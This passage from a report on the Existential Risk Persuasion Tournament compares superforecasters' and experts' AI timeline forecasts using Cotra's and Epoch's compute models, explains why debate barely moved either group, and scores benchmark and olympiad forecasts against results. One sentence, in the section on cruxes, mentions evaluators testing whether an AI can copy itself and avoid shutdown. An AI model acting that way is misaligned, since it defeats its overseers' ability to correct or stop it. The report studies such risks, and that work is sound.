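3. Multiply that sum by the number of operations a dollar will buy.
4. Reduce the requirement from the first step as algorithms improve, and find the probability that the affordable run is large enough.

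In symbols, a run is large enough when

*S* × *F* ≥ *R* / *A*

where *S* is spending, *F* is operations per dollar, *R* is the requirement with 2020 algorithms and *A* is the improvement in algorithms since then.

The model is named for its first step, in which Cotra compared the computation needed to train a machine with several biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution performed in producing it. She put 65% of the weight on three estimates for neural networks that scale with the brain's computing power, 10% on the evolution estimate, 10% on an estimate based on the size of the human genome and 5% on the lifetime estimate. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these estimates are too low.

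The XPT had no question about the requirement, so Hadshar left Cotra's distribution unchanged and replaced the other inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
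| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 3.4 |

The model uses the superforecasters' 2024 figures as its starting values for 2025. By 2050, spending reaches about $275 million and a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the largest affordable training run is about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. To account for algorithmic progress, the model converts this to the larger run that 2020 methods would need to match it, then compares the result with Cotra's distribution.

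The institute also ran the model with all of the superforecasters' most optimistic values at once, and again with all of their most pessimistic ones. The table shows the probability that enough computation for TAI will be attainable by each date.

| Year | Pessimistic inputs | Median inputs | Optimistic inputs | Cotra's 2020 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| 2050 | 7% | 20% | 32% | 46% |
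| 2100 | 31% | 60% | 71% | 78% |

The institute treats the two outer columns for the superforecasters as a 90% interval. This is reasonable if fast growth in spending tends to come with cheap hardware and rapid algorithmic progress. If the three were unrelated, they would rarely all be extreme at once, so the interval would be too wide. Even so, Cotra's probabilities are above the interval for all three years.

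With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date for TAI of about 2090. Hadshar's overview of the XPT's timeline forecasts gives about 2080 instead, but 2090 fits the model's other outputs better. The model gives a 35% probability of TAI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088. Cotra's own median was 2050 when she published the model in 2020 and 2040 after she revised it in 2022.

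Most of the difference comes from the long-run growth rates for spending and for the price of compute, and spending matters most. Cotra expected that by 2040 a company would be willing to spend about $100 billion on computation for a transformative model. The superforecasters' inputs give about $120 million for the same year, less than 1/800 as much. The starting price of compute explains none of the gap between 20% and 46% for 2050, because Cotra's 2020 model assumed fewer operations per dollar at the start (4 × 10¹⁷) than the superforecasters forecast.

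Algorithmic progress was the one input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra. The institute also tried a slower rate, because Cotra thought progress would be faster on narrow tasks like ImageNet than towards transformative AI. Lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years barely changed the results, probably because the model limits the total improvement by 2100 to between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the biological estimate. With a halving time of 1.6 years, algorithms would improve a hundredfold in under 11 years, so for several estimates the limit matters more than the rate.

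The institute also ran the model with forecasts from all the experts who answered, 14 to 21 people per question. Their inputs tended to be closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, but the results were similar to the superforecasters'. The exception was their most optimistic inputs, which gave 51% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%.

### Putting them into Epoch's model

Epoch released a similar model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a neural network's performance improves with more training computation and data. Like Cotra's model, it then projects future spending, hardware and algorithms. Its default settings assume that past trends continue, and Epoch's researchers say the results do not represent their overall view.

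In Epoch's model, Hadshar used the XPT forecasts for current spending, growth in spending and algorithmic progress. Question 47 did not match any of the model's hardware settings, so Hadshar kept Epoch's defaults for those. The superforecasters' forecasts put spending growth at 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts' at 5.7% to 19.5%, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%.

The superforecasters also expected slower progress in algorithms, at 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The article gives Epoch's range as 0.21 to 0.65 in some places and 0.35 to 0.75 in others. The superforecasters' range is below both, while the experts' range of 0.15 to 0.23 slightly overlaps the first.

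| Output | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | All experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The table gives averages of five runs because the model draws random samples and its results vary slightly between runs. One passage in the article gives the 2070 probabilities as 35% for superforecasters and 46% for experts. Those figures must be mistakes, because a median date before 2070 requires a probability above 50% by 2070. The 35% matches the output of Cotra's model for 2070, so it may have been copied by accident.

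Growth in spending again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending hardly mattered. A developer who starts at $35 million and raises spending by 34% a year reaches $60 million in less than two years, but at the roughly 9% a year that superforecasters expected, it takes more than six. In this model, the superforecasters' forecast of slow spending growth after GPT-4 therefore delayed TAI, while their underestimate of what GPT-4 cost had little effect.

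The choice of model affects the median about as much as the choice of forecasters. The superforecasters' inputs give a median of 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in Epoch's, a difference of 25 years. Within Epoch's model, replacing the default inputs with the superforecasters' moves the median by 29 years.

### Why these are not the forecasters' own dates

In the postmortem survey, superforecasters directly forecast a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070, far below the 35% from Cotra's model and the 53% from Epoch's. The survey's definition of TAI, which required a specific jump in world GDP, explains some of the gap. Many forecasters would also have rejected the models' assumptions, perhaps especially those about how much computation TAI requires.

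That assumption has a very large effect on the results. If the requirement is at the low end of Cotra's distribution, developers could afford it soon even with the slow growth in spending that superforecasters predicted, but at the high end even rapid growth might not be enough this century. The XPT forecasts don't indicate which is more likely.

Combining Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs also mixes different assumptions about spending. Cotra projected what a company would spend if it had already reached billion-dollar runs and saw a chance to build a transformative system. The superforecasters forecast spending in a world where they thought such a system was unlikely for decades. Someone who accepted Cotra's estimate of the compute required would probably also expect more spending, because a company close to building transformative AI would have an enormous incentive to pay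 for it. The combined result of 2090 is therefore based on a scenario that neither Cotra nor the superforecasters expected.

Cotra also warned against reading her model's output directly as the probability of TAI. The output is too high in the short term, because developers with enough computation might lack suitable data or regulatory approval, and too low in the long term, because researchers might find a completely different route to TAI. She thought the output was a reasonable rough guide for dates 10 to 50 years away, and 2090 was beyond that range.

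The exercises are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. If one accepts Cotra's distribution, it matters a great deal whether spending on the largest training run doubles every eight years or every ten months. Epoch's researchers found that it grew 2.4-fold a year, which means it doubled about every nine and a half months.

### Algorithms and effective compute

The XPT had separate questions on hardware, spending and algorithms, but an AI system's abilities depend on all three. Researchers combine them in a measure called effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's training to match the newer one without newer algorithms. The definition gives them about three months to adapt the old methods to the larger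 scale. If the newer model used twice the computation and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

The superforecasters' medians imply that effective compute would roughly double each year. Spending would grow by a factor of about 1.09 and operations per dollar by about 1.18, so the largest run would be about 1.29 times as big each year. Their medians for 2024 imply a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the quantity that question 45 asked about, and at this rate the largest run would reach 10²⁶ in about 2030. The ImageNet forecast adds a factor of about 1.54 for algorithms:

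1.09 × 1.18 × 1.54 ≈ 2.0

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency alone was improving about sixfold a year. That is about a 36-fold gain over two years, compared with 2.4-fold at the superforecasters' rate. The first figure is for general AI models, while question 48 was about image recognition. But Cotra and the institute had assumed that general progress would be slower than progress on ImageNet. If the sixfold estimate is even roughly right, general progress was several times faster than the superforecasters expected on ImageNet, and the institute adjusted in the wrong direction.

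One example of such progress is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in late 2024. It performed at or near GPT-4's level, and its final training run used only about $5 million to $6 million of compute. A forecaster who looked only at the cost of the largest training run would have missed this progress.

Both timelines models gave late dates with the superforecasters' inputs, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow slowly. Spending on a single run now looks like a weaker guide to progress than those results suggest.

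## What the forecasters argued and how little it moved them

Forecasters had reasons for late dates besides an expected slowdown in spending. They argued about whether larger models would keep improving, whether one system could master several skills, and whose predictions to trust. Hadshar collected these arguments from the teams' write-ups.

Forecasters' opinions varied far more than the group medians suggest. One write-up gave arguments for forecasts close to 0% that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and another gave arguments for 55%. A few members of one team expected advanced AI within ten years.

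### Whether scale would be enough

One of the main arguments for early dates was the scaling hypothesis, whose premise is that neural networks improve steadily as developers add computation and data. If that continues all the way to AGI, developers need no new theoretical idea, and the date depends mostly on how fast they can buy chips. One team noted that the hypothesis had recently become more popular, which made early dates look more credible.

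Several teams replied that deep learning may have limits that more computation can't remove. AGI would then have to wait for a breakthrough, and nobody can predict when one will come. One team added that earlier approaches to machine learning had also improved rapidly before they stalled, and that a trend line gives no warning of this. Suppose ability follows an S-shaped curve:

ability = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

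Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the growth rate, *t* is the year and *m* is the midpoint, the year when ability reaches half the ceiling. Long before *m*, the curve is almost identical to the exponential *L* × *e*^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). Data from those years are enough to estimate *k*, but a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits them as well as a high ceiling with a late one. Years of rapid progress therefore can't rule out a plateau, but they aren't evidence that one is near.

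A team that mostly expected late dates admitted that it "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". It thought scaling probably wouldn't overcome some obstacles, but that the Bostrom question could resolve positively this century even if developers didn't overcome all of them.

Both sides have turned out to be partly right. Progress has continued, but not through scale alone. Algorithms have also improved quickly, and from late 2024 developers made large gains by training models to reason at length before answering. New ideas mattered, as the sceptics expected, but this one arrived in about two years rather than decades.

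Other teams argued that AI would do well only where reliable training data is plentiful, because models learn from huge collections of digital records and most human behaviour leaves no such record. Hadshar lists no reply to this argument. Developers have since got around much of the problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can learn from its own attempts. The argument has held up better for work whose quality is hard to check.

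Money was another possible limit. One team cited a note from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. If spending had followed its 2018 trend, the largest experiment would have cost about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the budgets of the biggest companies. The team concluded that growth had to slow. Another team suggested that training runs could keep growing if a new technology, such as optical neural networks, made computation much cheaper.

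Spending did fall well short of the 2018 trend, since nobody spent close to $200 billion on a training run in 2024. But the shortfall didn't justify the superforecasters' forecast of very slow growth, because even the much faster growth that Epoch measured is below the old trend.

### Four skills in one system

Forecasters also gave late dates for advanced AI because the question required a single system to have all four abilities. The best-known systems of 2022 were mostly specialised, so several teams expected that combining the abilities would take much longer than achieving each separately. One team cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were still highly specialised. The team assumed that an adversarial Turing test would expose this weakness.

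The counterexample at the time was Gato, which DeepMind had released a few months earlier. A single Gato network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Since then, general-purpose chatbots have combined broad question-answering with programming, which weakens the argument about specialisation. The teams' other worry, that nobody would test one system on all four criteria, still applies.

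Another team expected the last part of the problem to be the hardest. It gave the example of driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work and the last 10% takes the rest. If the Turing test is similar, a system that fools most judges for ten minutes could still be far from fooling them reliably for two hours.

The same team's write-up also included an argument for early dates. AI researchers had often accomplished seemingly impossible tasks within a decade or two of taking them on, so a system might meet the criteria by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The question is still open, so nobody yet knows how hard the last part is.

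Some arguments for late dates had little to do with the technology. Teams mentioned recessions, new laws, and sabotage by criminals or hostile states. One team pointed out that a war could halt AI research or speed it up through an arms race. Another suggested that we might live in a simulation whose operators would prevent AGI.

None of these things has stopped AI development so far, but small risks add up over a century. If there were a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that ended AI research, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be about 32%. So even someone who thinks the technology is nearly ready could reasonably have some doubt about AGI by 2100.

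### Whose record to trust

Many of the arguments were about earlier predictions of AI rather than AI itself. Several teams argued that people had overestimated progress for decades, so forecasters should discount anyone who expected AGI soon. They cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 had been too optimistic.

Other forecasters replied that AI had recently reached milestones sooner than experts expected, so forecast dates should move earlier. One team thought the main difference among its members was that some extrapolated from the models of the past year or two, while others considered the roughly 75 years since people first proposed AI.

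Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, tried to persuade the sceptics. He recalled that many of them suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could see why, because anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen decades of exaggeration. McCluskey thought people had now switched to underestimating progress, but in 2022 he had little evidence he could put into words.

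The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, so the recent past was the better guide for short-run forecasts. But these benchmarks are much narrower than AGI, and Kurzweil's critics were mostly worried about claims of human-level AI.

Forecasters also disagreed about how far to defer to people who had studied the subject. One team thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Cotra, Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, since they had put a lot of thought into their forecasts. Cotra and the Metaculus community were also moving their dates earlier.

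The same team cited AI Impacts' surveys of researchers as further evidence of this trend. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2061, which was 45 years away. Those surveyed in 2022 gave the same chance by 2059, which was 37 years away. The date moved only two years earlier, but the team described the timeline as eight years shorter, which includes the six years that passed between the surveys.

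Forecasters who change their minds in response to the same new models don't provide independent evidence either. One team's write-up listed several of the models behind the shift on Metaculus, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The superforecasters could judge those models for themselves, so treating each Metaculus or expert revision as separate evidence would count the same models several times.

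Another team replied more simply that AI experts and enthusiasts tend to be far too optimistic. The forecasters this team distrusted have mostly kept moving their dates earlier, as AI researchers did in the 2023 survey, but agreeing with later forecasts doesn't necessarily make a forecast right.

### How far the forecasts moved

The institute reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash".

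Hadshar reports how the spread of forecasts on the two broadest timeline questions changed during the tournament. Spread here means the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical forecast was from the group's average.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Fell 38% | Rose 35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Fell 42% | Rose 207% |

The superforecasters' forecasts ended up closer together, while the AI specialists' ended up further apart. But only nine specialists forecast on the first question and five on the second, so one person could have caused a change this large.

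Suppose five specialists put the chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 at 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. The standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points. If the specialist at 55% moves to 95% and nobody else moves, the standard deviation rises by 205%, to 24.1 points, while the median stays at 45%.

The 35% rise for advanced AI is also unreliable because it is based on only nine people. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about two-thirds of the observed figure to almost twice it. For the 33 superforecasters, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the observed figure, so their greater agreement is less likely to be due to chance. But date forecasts can have a long tail, and the standard deviation can shrink a lot if a few people abandon very late dates.

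At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' and specialists' medians were still 14 years apart on advanced AI and 25.5 percentage points apart on Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. Hadshar gives only these final medians, not the starting ones, so we can't tell whether the groups converged. The superforecasters' agreement with one another also doesn't mean that they moved towards the experts.

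In the interview, Karger gave each group's median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at the start and end of the tournament. The superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI specialists went from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Only the specialists moved towards the other group, because the superforecasters lowered their forecast too.

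Karger said the narrowing was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but he didn't put much weight on this result. Teammates read the same arguments, so their forecasts probably weren't independent. A standard correction divides the number of forecasters by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between its members' forecasts. With groups of twelve and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 3.2, so 88 forecasters would provide about as much information as 28 independent ones.

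Outside reviewers also wanted more statistical analysis. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two reviews of the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that the researchers had apparently not acted on several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. It based this on the AI model Claude's comparison of the paper's versions, and acknowledged that the comparison might be wrong or the suggested changes unwarranted.

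### Why the groups did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but less so if they were "boundedly rational" and looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They suggest that people did this more when events were less likely to embarrass them soon.

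Two Bayesians can still disagree after hearing the same argument. A Bayesian multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor that depends on how strongly the new evidence supports it. The superforecasters' 20.5% for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 corresponds to odds of about 0.26, and the specialists' 46% to odds of about 0.85. If an argument doubled the odds for both groups, their probabilities would rise to 34% and 63%, and the gap would widen from 25.5 to 29 percentage points.

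Bayesians should also learn from the disagreement itself, because well-informed and honest people who hold a different view may know something they don't. Participants in the tournament had four months to learn about each other's views, but changed their own very little.

Karger and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for their explanation. The participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

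In the interview, Karger raised another possible explanation for the difference between short-run and long-run forecasts. An exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its start. Suppose one forecaster expects a quantity to grow by 20% a year and another expects 40%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.36 after two years, but by a factor of about 75 after 28 years. Unbiased people could therefore nearly agree about 2024 and disagree widely about 2050.

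The overestimates of other people's forecasts are stronger evidence, but worried participants may simply have assumed that others thought like their own friends and colleagues. Both findings are about worried participants, and concern forecasts of AI risk rather than timelines. The same bias could have made superforecasters too attached to late dates.

Participants themselves put more blame on the format, including the slow comment threads. One said they lost motivation because everything took longer than expected and other people's notes often seemed hasty, and they would have preferred teams of about three to five. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

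McCluskey thought participants spread their efforts too thinly. By his count they had 59 questions to discuss, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to discuss a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

His main success came from doing this with one person, who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. The person then accepted that the problem might be solvable, but McCluskey suspected there were other objections that the two never discussed.

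Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the two made no progress. Karger said he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

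A better format may not have been enough to change the forecasters' minds. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not, even though they had by then seen much stronger evidence of AI progress than anyone could have offered them in the tournament.

The choice of participants may also have limited persuasion. An institute employee noted that most of the experts had already formed careful views on the subject. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. If so, the tournament missed people with strong views on both sides, and the disagreement outside it may be larger.

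The high dropout rate among experts makes it harder to measure how much they changed their forecasts. Karger thought those who left probably wouldn't have changed their minds much. The institute could check whether the dropouts' initial forecasts differed from those of the people who stayed, but not how the dropouts would have responded to months of debate.

### A smaller debate about AI alone

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a format that addressed many of these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

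The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

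Participants forecast the probability that AI would by 2100 cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't credit the debate for their changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

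This result weakens the idea that the XPT groups failed to converge mainly because they misunderstood each other. The groups in the smaller debate could summarise each other's arguments well, and they still disagreed. But the institute had chosen them because they disagreed so strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

The groups also looked for "cruxes", or short-term questions (usually resolving by 2030) whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their risk forecast would be if it happened and if it didn't.

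One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Good cruxes are hard to find partly because two forecasters can't expect a question about some future event to bring them closer together unless they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give the event a 50% chance. If it happens, they will move to 30% and 1.5%, and if it doesn't, to 10% and 0.5%. The gap will be either 28.5 or 9.5 points, so although the question can be very informative, the average gap is still 19 points.

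Participants judged the cruxes one at a time. Karger noted that several surprises in the same direction might change more minds, and that people may not be good at predicting how they would react. Even so, many questions about AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to be strong cruxes. The sceptics were more interested in real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Rapid progress on benchmarks might therefore change people's timelines without much changing their views on risk.

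The two groups agreed surprisingly closely about one milestone, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. In the XPT's postmortem survey, superforecasters had given AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. The later deadline and the focus on cognitive work may explain much of the difference. The two groups could also agree about 2100 and still disagree about whether such AI will arrive in the 2030s or the 2080s.

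The groups were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to cause severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people even after AI could do most cognitive work.

The groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included large falls in population or human wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

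Timelines explain part of the disagreement about risk, but probably not all of it. In the XPT's postmortem survey, superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 if AGI existed by 2070, compared with 0.38% in the tournament without that assumption. Even with this earlier date for AGI, their estimate was below the 3% that AI specialists had given without the assumption.

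## Benchmark and olympiad forecasts against the results

By mid-2025, four of the XPT's questions about AI capabilities had resolved. Three were about the best AI scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, and the fourth was about the year AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI did better on all four than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual results.

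| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

For test scores, these figures are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would be very unlikely. The experts considered each result at least twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but their probability was close to 50% only for QuALITY.

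These gaps are small compared with others in the tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk.

### The three benchmarks

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce an answer rather than choose from a list, so guessing rarely works. The best score was about 7% until mid-2022, when Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva scored 50.3%.

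Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the domain experts' final forecasts for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was lower than the experts' and more than 15 points above their own median, so their median must have been below 80%.

By June 2023 the record on the MATH dataset was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 OpenAI had tuned for mathematics. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025, almost exactly the experts' 95th percentile.

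MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. In the summer of 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, and Google raised it to about 75% shortly before the XPT forecasts closed. Less than five months later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and by the end of 2024 the best models scored above 90%.

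OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, so participants forecasting MMLU scores that autumn were partly forecasting a result that a company already knew. One participant wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that they had seen GPT-4's result many months before the public and had stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason. So few AI specialists took part that one more well-informed forecast might have changed their median.

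QuALITY tests reading comprehension on passages of several thousand words, again with four options per question. When its creators published it in December 2021, their best model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, while people answered 93.5% correctly. The test was hard partly because many language models of the time could not process a whole passage at once.

Metaculus forecasters made the opposite mistake on a related question, predicting too high a score. That question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score...* (2022), covered only QuALITY's harder questions and resolved at 69.7 in January 2025. The forecasters had expected 80.6 and given about a 75% chance to a score above 71.4.

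An SAT-style score subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. If a model answers every question and gets a fraction *a* right, its score is

*a* − (1 − *a*)/3

so a score of 69.7% means that about 77% of the answers were right. Most Metaculus forecasters could also take account of GPT-4, which may be why they expected more than the XPT participants had. The low result may partly reflect how few developers still bothered to report QuALITY scores by 2024.

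### How superforecasters reacted to Minerva

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva came within five points of that score around the time they submitted these forecasts, and the tuned version of GPT-4 passed it the following spring.

By October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal. Their final 95th percentile was certainly above 69.6%, because in August 2023, when the record was already 69.6%, Metaculus still gave about a 75% chance that the 2024 result would fall below that percentile.

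The experts' first forecasts for MATH weren't as low. Steinhardt suggested that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time in the first stage. He still thought the superforecasters' intuitions had been badly calibrated. A limit of 55% was well above the earlier record of 7%, but it left almost no room for a jump like Minerva's.

The same people argued about AGI for four months and barely changed their minds, which is some evidence that forecasters respond to results rather than arguments. But the benchmark result also made some forecasts impossible, and no result available in 2022 could rule out a date for AGI in the same way. A record score can't go down, so once Minerva had scored 50.3%, every forecast below that was impossible. A superforecaster who ignored the news would have been forecasting almost no progress in two years.

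One XPT participant compared Minerva's score with the 12.7% that forecasters in an earlier Steinhardt contest had predicted for the same date, and took the gap as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The argument concerns how often forecasters go wrong, so it applies to every AI question in the tournament.

The superforecasters apparently didn't apply it very widely. Even on MATH, they gave the eventual result a probability of only 9.3% in their revised forecasts. They had accepted the new record but still underestimated how fast it would rise.

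### Steinhardt's early assessment

Steinhardt assessed the XPT's MATH and MMLU forecasts in the summer of 2023. He had been running his own forecasting project on the same benchmarks and wanted to compare several groups' forecasts. No one could score the XPT's forecasts yet because they were for 2024 and 2030.

He proposed three ways to judge a forecast early:

- If the record has already passed the 2024 forecast, the forecast was definitely bad.
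- If current trends would take the score far above or below the forecast, it was probably bad.
- If the forecast differs greatly from Metaculus's current forecast for 2024, it was arguably bad, because Metaculus has an extra year of information.

Steinhardt relied mainly on Metaculus. He used its August 2023 forecast for each benchmark to calculate the probability that the 2024 score would exceed each XPT group's 95th percentile.

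| Metaculus's probability that the score would exceed | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 95th percentile | 25% | 50% |
| Domain experts' 95th percentile | 15% | 30% |

On MMLU, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance to an outcome that the superforecasters had given a 5% chance. The experts looked better on both benchmarks because their medians were higher, even though their ranges were narrower.

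Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and finally the superforecasters on Hypermind, another platform.

Steinhardt judged the forecasters at the top of this ranking, himself and Metaculus, on actual scores from June 2023, but judged the XPT groups on Metaculus forecasts for a year later. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He was also ranking himself, and acknowledged that two benchmarks were a small sample. However, he made his forecasts in July 2022, while XPT participants could revise theirs until the end of October, and some of them had read his blog.

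Steinhardt had also forecast the 2024 MATH score, which allows a more direct comparison. His median was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% rather than 95%. Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile, about half the chance it gave for the experts'. His advantage therefore came from allowing slightly more for a surprisingly high score, which he credited to practice. If the 94.8% on Barnett's question is a fair guide to the final result, this difference didn't matter, because the score was below both 95th percentiles.

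The later results support the lower part of his ranking, at least for the two XPT groups. On both benchmarks he examined, the experts had given the actual result a higher probability than the superforecasters did.

This surprised Steinhardt somewhat, because a year earlier he had thought experts were underestimating progress even more than forecasters were. He thought the experts who chose to enter a tournament might be better informed than most. He also thought they had put in more effort, since his earlier impression came from casual hallway conversations, whereas the XPT required exact numbers and offered some money for accuracy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats his earlier judgment as if it applied to the 2023 results, but he concluded the opposite about them.

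### The olympiad

The IMO is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. They have to write full proofs, so a correct answer without a valid argument earns few points. About a twelfth of contestants receive gold medals.

In 2022, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI won gold in July 2025.

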